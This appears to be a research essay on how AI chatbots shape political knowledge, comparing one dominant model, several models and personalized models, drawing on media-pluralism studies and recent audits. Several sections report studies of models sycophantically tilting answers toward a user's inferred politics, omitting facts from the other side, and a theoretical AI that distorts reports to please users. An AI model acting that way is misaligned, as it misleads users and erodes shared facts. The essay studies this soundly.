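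They give the example of ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim and rural members approved. The coalition survived because its leaders had met regularly for years and learned to negotiate their differences. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation. A chatbot could have explained the ruling accurately to every member, but that would not have resolved their disagreement, which was about abortion itself.

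Organised groups can also benefit from models that differ. Farrell and Han ask whether an AI that openly favours one perspective might sometimes be more useful for solving problems than one that looks for common ground. A tenants' union could use such a model to find weaknesses in a landlord's case, just as it would use its own lawyer. But the two sides would still need to agree on how much rents had risen. The objection therefore shows only that shared facts are not enough for democracy, and Farrell and Han treat AI's effect on organised groups as a subject for research.

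### Whether Grok still fits the argument

When Matthews wrote that Grok doesn't end up with Elon Musk's politics, the evidence supported him. But in Convovo's October 2026 test, Grok and GPT mostly recommended candidates from opposite parties. Whatever caused the change, similar training text did not keep the two models' political recommendations alike, so the third premise is too strong. The failure in 2025 may have shown only that xAI's instructions were crude, and Chinese models had already shown that a company can control a model's answers without removing what it has learned.

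The first premise holds up better, because recommending a candidate is different from describing an event. In the Swedish study, an earlier 2026 version of Grok still agreed with its rivals on most policy proposals. None of the autumn tests measured whether Grok and GPT now disagree about the facts of a case like the shooting in Minneapolis.

But models can agree on every fact they both mention and still leave their users with different impressions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that the two models in Convovo's test also differed sharply in their sources and search patterns. The German science magazine Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the models' slant to the sources and topics they select. If one model looks up border crossings and the other looks up healthcare costs, both can report accurate figures and still recommend opposite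 candidates.

The models could also come to have fewer sources in common. In late 2025 xAI released Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), one aim was to offer an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia, which critics accuse of a liberal slant. If Grok came to rely on Grokipedia while its rivals kept relying on Wikipedia, the models would share less text and so be less likely to agree.

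Researchers could test this by asking each new version of Grok and its rivals the same factual questions about politically charged events, and recording which relevant facts each answer leaves out. If the answers stayed similar, Matthews and Williams would be right about facts and wrong only about political advice. Even if Grok's answers diverged from the others, the immediate effect on the public would be limited. Far fewer Americans use Grok than ChatGPT, so most people would still get their answers from models that largely agree.

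## Variety across models or within each model

A few models that agree with each other can still show people several views by presenting them in the same answer. Media scholars distinguish external variety, in which different views come from separate sources, from internal variety, in which one source presents them side by side. A town with a socialist newspaper and a conservative one has external variety, while a town whose only newspaper prints columnists from both camps has internal variety. Internal variety exposes people to the other side even if they weren't looking for it, whereas external variety requires them to go to a second source. But internal variety also leaves one editor to decide which views deserve space.

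### What is on offer and what people see

In *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, Napoli (1999) divided media diversity into source, content and exposure diversity. Source diversity is about how many separate outlets there are, content diversity about the range of material they offer, and exposure diversity about the range that people actually watch or read.

Adding more sources can reduce the range of arguments each person hears. Suppose a town has two television stations, and each reports the arguments for and against a new tax. Ten stations then replace them, five arguing for the tax and five against. Both sides are still on air, but someone who watches a single station now hears only one of them. Even if that person adds a second station at random, the chance that it argues the other side is only 56%.

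Helberger points out in *Diversity by design* (2011) that abundance also forces people to choose. Audiences could hardly avoid a programme when there were few channels, but with many, a programme made for a minority or by a newcomer may never reach even the people who would like it. Napoli argued in *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered* (2011) that with so many outlets available, what people consume matters more than how many sources they could consume. In 2012 the British regulator Ofcom similarly described the ideal as a country where the large majority of people use a range of news sources.

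Policymakers have found this ideal hard to pursue because a democratic government can't make people read things. They also disagree about its purpose. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, show that different ideas of democracy call for different designs. People who mainly value individual choice want users to know their options and control their settings. Those who value reasoned debate want opposing arguments presented together, and radical democrats want room for voices that the mainstream ignores, even if the design has to be deliberately one-sided. For AI, a choice of political perspectives would serve individual choice, a model that presents opposing arguments together would serve debate, and an openly partisan model could serve dissent.

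### The Fairness Doctrine

The United States once required variety within each broadcaster by law. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out the Fairness Doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. Stations had to balance their output as a whole, but not each programme. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. By 1985 the FCC had decided that the rule was counterproductive because stations skipped controversial subjects to avoid giving airtime to replies. It abolished the doctrine in 1987.

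Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found some support for the FCC's view in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997). Between 1987 and 1995, the share of AM radio stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from about 7% to about 28%. But music was moving to FM at the time, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. The doctrine's repeal probably contributed, though it is hard to tell how much.

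In Napoli's terms, these figures describe content rather than exposure. Much of the new programming was conservative talk radio, so the range of opinion on air may have grown while many listeners heard a narrower range than before. Nobody measured whether they became better or worse informed. The doctrine's repeal also can't explain everything people blame on it. The doctrine applied to stations that used the public airwaves, so it probably wouldn't have covered a cable channel such as Fox News.

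A fairness rule for chatbots could discourage discussion of controversial subjects, the side effect that worried the FCC. A company can avoid the trouble of presenting every side by making its model decline to discuss the subject.

### Public-service and commercial television

Many European countries went further and paid for broadcasters with a duty to inform the public impartially. James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues compared the results in *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009), analysing news coverage and testing about 1,000 adults in each of four countries. American television was almost entirely commercial, public broadcasters dominated in Denmark and Finland, and Britain had a mixture.

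Americans knew the least about public affairs, especially foreign affairs. On serious news, the knowledge gap between the most and least educated was roughly 40 percentage points in the United States, under 15 in Britain and Finland, and almost nothing in Denmark. Curran and colleagues think this was partly because European public channels showed news several times during peak hours, so people who weren't looking for it saw some anyway.

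Four countries are too few to separate the effect of television from that of schools, inequality or party systems. A later study by Stuart Soroka and colleagues, *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), compared viewers within six countries. It found that public television news generally increased people's knowledge more than commercial news did, but some public broadcasters were much less effective than others.

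Neither study isolates the effect of internal variety, because public broadcasters also carry more serious news and reach people who have little interest in politics. A chatbot that gave balanced answers would share only the broadcasters' impartiality, and would reach only people who asked it a political question.

### Models that present a range of views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a single model to reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer to a question in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective the user asks for. A distributional model varies its answers to a question, giving each one as often as people in a given population would.

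These designs have very different effects on what one person sees. If 60% of a country supports the death penalty, about 60% of a distributional model's answers would support it too. Someone who asked once would see only one side, whereas an Overton pluralistic model would give them both sides in a single answer.

Partisans might reject such answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to highly charged, and had five models answer them normally. They also had GPT-5.4 write three other versions: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model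 had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People's approval was only about 0.06 points lower when they read a balanced answer than when they read one that took their side. Grok's normal answers were also almost equally popular with both sides, but less popular than the balanced ones. The study's definition of neutrality therefore has two steps. It first rules out any answer if there is an alternative that one side likes more and the other side likes no less. Of the rest, it picks the one with the most equal approval. The balanced answer met this definition on 60% of the issues, and no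 other type of answer met it on more than 15%.

The drop in approval for balanced answers varied a lot by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side. One participant complained that school vouchers were simply wrong and had no second side.

These ratings probably overstate how well a balanced model would compete. Nobody had to choose between a balanced model and one that shared their views, and people may approve of balance without seeking it out. When He and colleagues let people choose between a left-wing and a right-wing bot, most liberals and most conservatives picked the bot on their own side, but they weren't offered a balanced one.

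Balance also suits disputes about values better than questions of fact, where equal space can mislead. The researchers deliberately chose value disputes, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is warming. If the unemployment rate is 5% and a model gives equal weight to that figure and an unfounded estimate of 15%, a reader who averages the two will believe the rate is 10%. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first.

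Someone therefore has to decide which answers are reasonable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes a measure by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues that scores a model by the share of reasonable perspectives its answer includes. Adding another reasonable view always raises the score, but it also makes the answer longer and may annoy people who think that view has no place there. If nearly everybody uses one model, a view that its developer considers unreasonable will disappear from nearly everybody's answers.

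### Second opinions

Other proposals would keep separate models but make it easier for people to see more than one answer. In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, Shur-Ofry worries that language models narrow people's horizons even when their answers are correct, because the models favour whatever is already popular. In early experiments, Shur-Ofry asked ChatGPT about subjects such as important people of the 19th century and the best television series. Shur-Ofry proposes that AI systems should show users several options, or at least tell them that others exist, and encourage them to look further. Developers could build this into a model's answers, or users could get a second opinion from another AI system.

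A second model's opinion is worth more if that model is really different from the first. The 2024 position paper *Model Plurality* argues that developers should vary models' data, architecture and training methods and the wider market in which they compete, not just their values. That recommendation fits the evidence on correlated errors. The paper's aim is broader than accuracy, and includes leaving room for new values to develop through models that describe the world in different ways.

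Some tools already put several models' answers on one screen. The website Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers and lets them vote for the better one. LLM Council, which the programmer Andrej Karpathy released in November 2025, sends a question to models from several companies. The models rank each other's anonymized answers, and one model writes the final answer. The user can also read each original answer.

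Tools like these make it easier to be Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader, and they show competing answers at the same time, which protected people best in Chong and Druckman's framing experiments. But a user who reads only the final answer depends on the model that wrote it, which may leave out whatever it disagreed with. Agreement among the models can also seem like stronger evidence than it is, since Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. And the people who install such a tool are likely to be those who would have checked anyway. A search engine that showed two models' answers by default would reach far more people who don't check answers themselves.

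### One chatbot, two audiences

Personalization can make one model behave more like two different models. The best evidence so far on how much this happens in people's own accounts is the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT's memory. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Through each participant's account, a browser extension asked ChatGPT about the candidates, the government, local election news and how to vote. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

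ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the repetition let the researchers separate the effect of memory from chance differences in slant. On average, memory tilted answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers each moved by that much, memory would widen the gap between them by less than 0.2 points on the AI judges' seven-point scale.

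Two published examples show that a shift towards the user's side can make an answer either more or less balanced. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that leaned 1.5 points towards the Democrats with memory off, and an even answer with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an even answer with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges gave the answer the most pro-Democratic score possible.

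The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change. The audit may also understate personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But the participants agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT answers, so they may not be typical. The audit measured slant, not accuracy, so it can't show whether either party's supporters got less accurate information.

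### Learning to please each side

A company could accidentally make this division worse by training on users' ratings. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training models on Democratic and Republican preferences in equal parts, with each example stating the user's party. They then asked the models 160 new questions, each once as a Democrat and once as a Republican.

Mistral-7B answered the two differently on about 19% to 24% of the questions, depending on the format, and the differences usually suited the user's party. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3% to 4%, and those differences had almost no political direction. The results for GPT-OSS-20B were less consistent. Each model had only one training run, so the exact numbers might differ in another run.

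The pattern reverses the result of the team's main experiment, where copies of Qwen with different audiences drifted furthest apart and copies of Mistral the least. Some models may respond to a divided public by changing their general position, while others learn to tell users apart. Even when the ratings were perfectly balanced, Mistral learned to give the parties different answers, because it could see which party each rating came from. So a company that pools ratings to keep its model neutral would also have to hide the raters' politics, or check that the model treats people alike.

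### Who gets an answer

The largest differences appear when users describe their views at length. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each, an invented user expressed a view over several messages without naming a party, asked a question such as "should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges rated each answer on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if the system took no position of its own, even if it described both sides.

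| System | Refusals on abortion | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for the systems that usually refused are based on few answers, so GPT's averages are the most reliable.

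A single score for each system would hide most of this variation. A system that always refuses, one that always gives a centrist answer and one that agrees with everybody could all have an average score of 5. Users can't see the difference either, because each sees only their own conversation.

On climate change, a question with a factual answer, five of the six systems gave sceptics the same answer as everyone else, while Grok gave more ground to sceptics. This contrast with moral questions may be the most important result for public epistemics, because it means that a model can give users different answers on a moral question such as abortion without giving them different facts. That is reassuring, but climate change is an easy case, because the evidence is overwhelming and developers know that testers will ask about it. Models have more room to please people on questions such as the effects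 of tariffs or rent control.

Users may also find the tilt hard to notice. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 invented news items on disputed policies and asked for an opinion. The prompt included a description of the user's political group, a personal argument for one side, both, or neither. The group description alone shifted all 13 models towards the views they associated with that group.

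AI judges also found that responses left out one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had only the user's group, and 28% when it had only the user's argument. A model can therefore slant its answer based on a user's inferred views while still appearing fairly balanced. The inference can also be wrong. When a user from a conservative group argued for a left-wing position, two of the models still moved strongly to the right.

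### An adviser that wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows why users can only partly correct for all this by discounting whatever suits their own politics. In its theory, an AI has better information than the user about some fact that matters to the user's decision. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe and makes that advice depend less on the facts.

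This example, which is not from the paper, illustrates both effects. Suppose 50 of 100 tax cuts helped the economy and the other 50 failed to. A right-leaning user hopes to hear that each one helped, so the AI correctly reports all 50 successes but also reports 25 of the failures as successes. For a left-leaning user, it correctly reports all 50 failures but reports 25 of the successes as failures.

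| | Honest AI | Pleasing AI, user knows | Pleasing AI, user doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief that a tax cut helped, right-leaning user | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Average belief that a tax cut helped, left-leaning user | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tax cuts judged correctly | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Users who don't know about the tilt mistake the AI's politeness for evidence, and the two sides end up 50 points apart. A right-leaning user who does know discounts reports of success, because only two-thirds of them are true. That user's beliefs are no longer biased on average. But the user can't tell which of the 75 reported successes were really failures, and so still gets a quarter of the cases wrong.

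Users would benefit somewhat from asking the same question as if they belonged to the other side. In the example, the two versions agree on half the tax cuts and are always right when they agree, so the user would be certain about 50 cases instead of 25.

Egorov and Sonin also conclude that better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need help get the worst advice. They also find that users who become better at interpreting the AI can cause it to communicate less clearly, and that the distortion is greatest when people's hopes and beliefs conflict. For example, a conservative who wants a tax cut to have worked but suspects that it failed is at more risk than one who is already sure it worked. This differs from the usual echo chamber, in which people hear what they already believe repeated.

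*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a paper by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, suggests that the practical damage may be modest. In its experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

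Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. A deliberately more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot did. These results don't contradict Egorov and Sonin's model, in which sophisticated users learn less than they would from an honest adviser but can still learn more than with no adviser. However, each conversation concerned a single decision, and most of the tasks weren't political. People may discount flattery more readily about an investment than about their party.

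### The four arrangements compared

Each way of supplying AI models to the public has a different weakness. The table assumes that the models give one main answer to each factual question.

| Arrangement | Accuracy of the average belief | Factual disagreement | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant model | As good as the model, since nothing offsets its errors | Low | Fast once the developer acts, but errors are hard to notice |
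| Several similar models | Slightly better, because few errors cancel out | Low | Rivals expose some errors but share many others |
| Several different models | Better if their errors differ and no model has too large an audience | Low if people mix or compare models, high if they sort by party | Errors are easy to notice, but people may reject a rival's correction |
| One personalizing model | Tilts cancel out only if opposing groups balance, and shared errors remain | Depends on the tilt, which seems small in ChatGPT | One developer can fix it, but users can't see each other's answers |

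The dominant model does better in this table than critics of monopoly might expect, at least while it is accurate. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people in Britain learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web. A public that shared one such model could be fairly well informed and agree on most facts. Its main problem would be finding the mistakes that everyone shared.

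Variety within each model would help most where people use different models but rarely compare them. In the earlier example of a society where unemployment is 5%, two models give figures of 3% and 7%. If each model also reported the other's figure and explained the disagreement, users of either would know that the number was in doubt, and those who took the midpoint would be right. Factual disagreement would fall without anyone switching models, and people would have a reason to check the source.

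Variety within each model would help much less if all the models shared an error. If a dominant model wrongly estimated the rate at 6%, it might present a range from 5.5% to 6.5% that still excluded the true figure. A model can offer only answers that it has learned and that its developer considers reasonable. Having at least one independently built model is therefore useful even if few people consult it, as long as journalists or researchers do and the public hears what they find.

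Personalization needs a different check, because consulting a second model won't show whether the first gives other people different answers. Researchers can compare real accounts, as the Princeton team did, or use invented users, as Timoneda did. Egorov and Sonin also describe a test for questions whose true answer researchers can't change. Researchers would vary what a user hopes is true and what the user already believes, independently of each other, and could work out how closely the advice follows the facts from how it changes.
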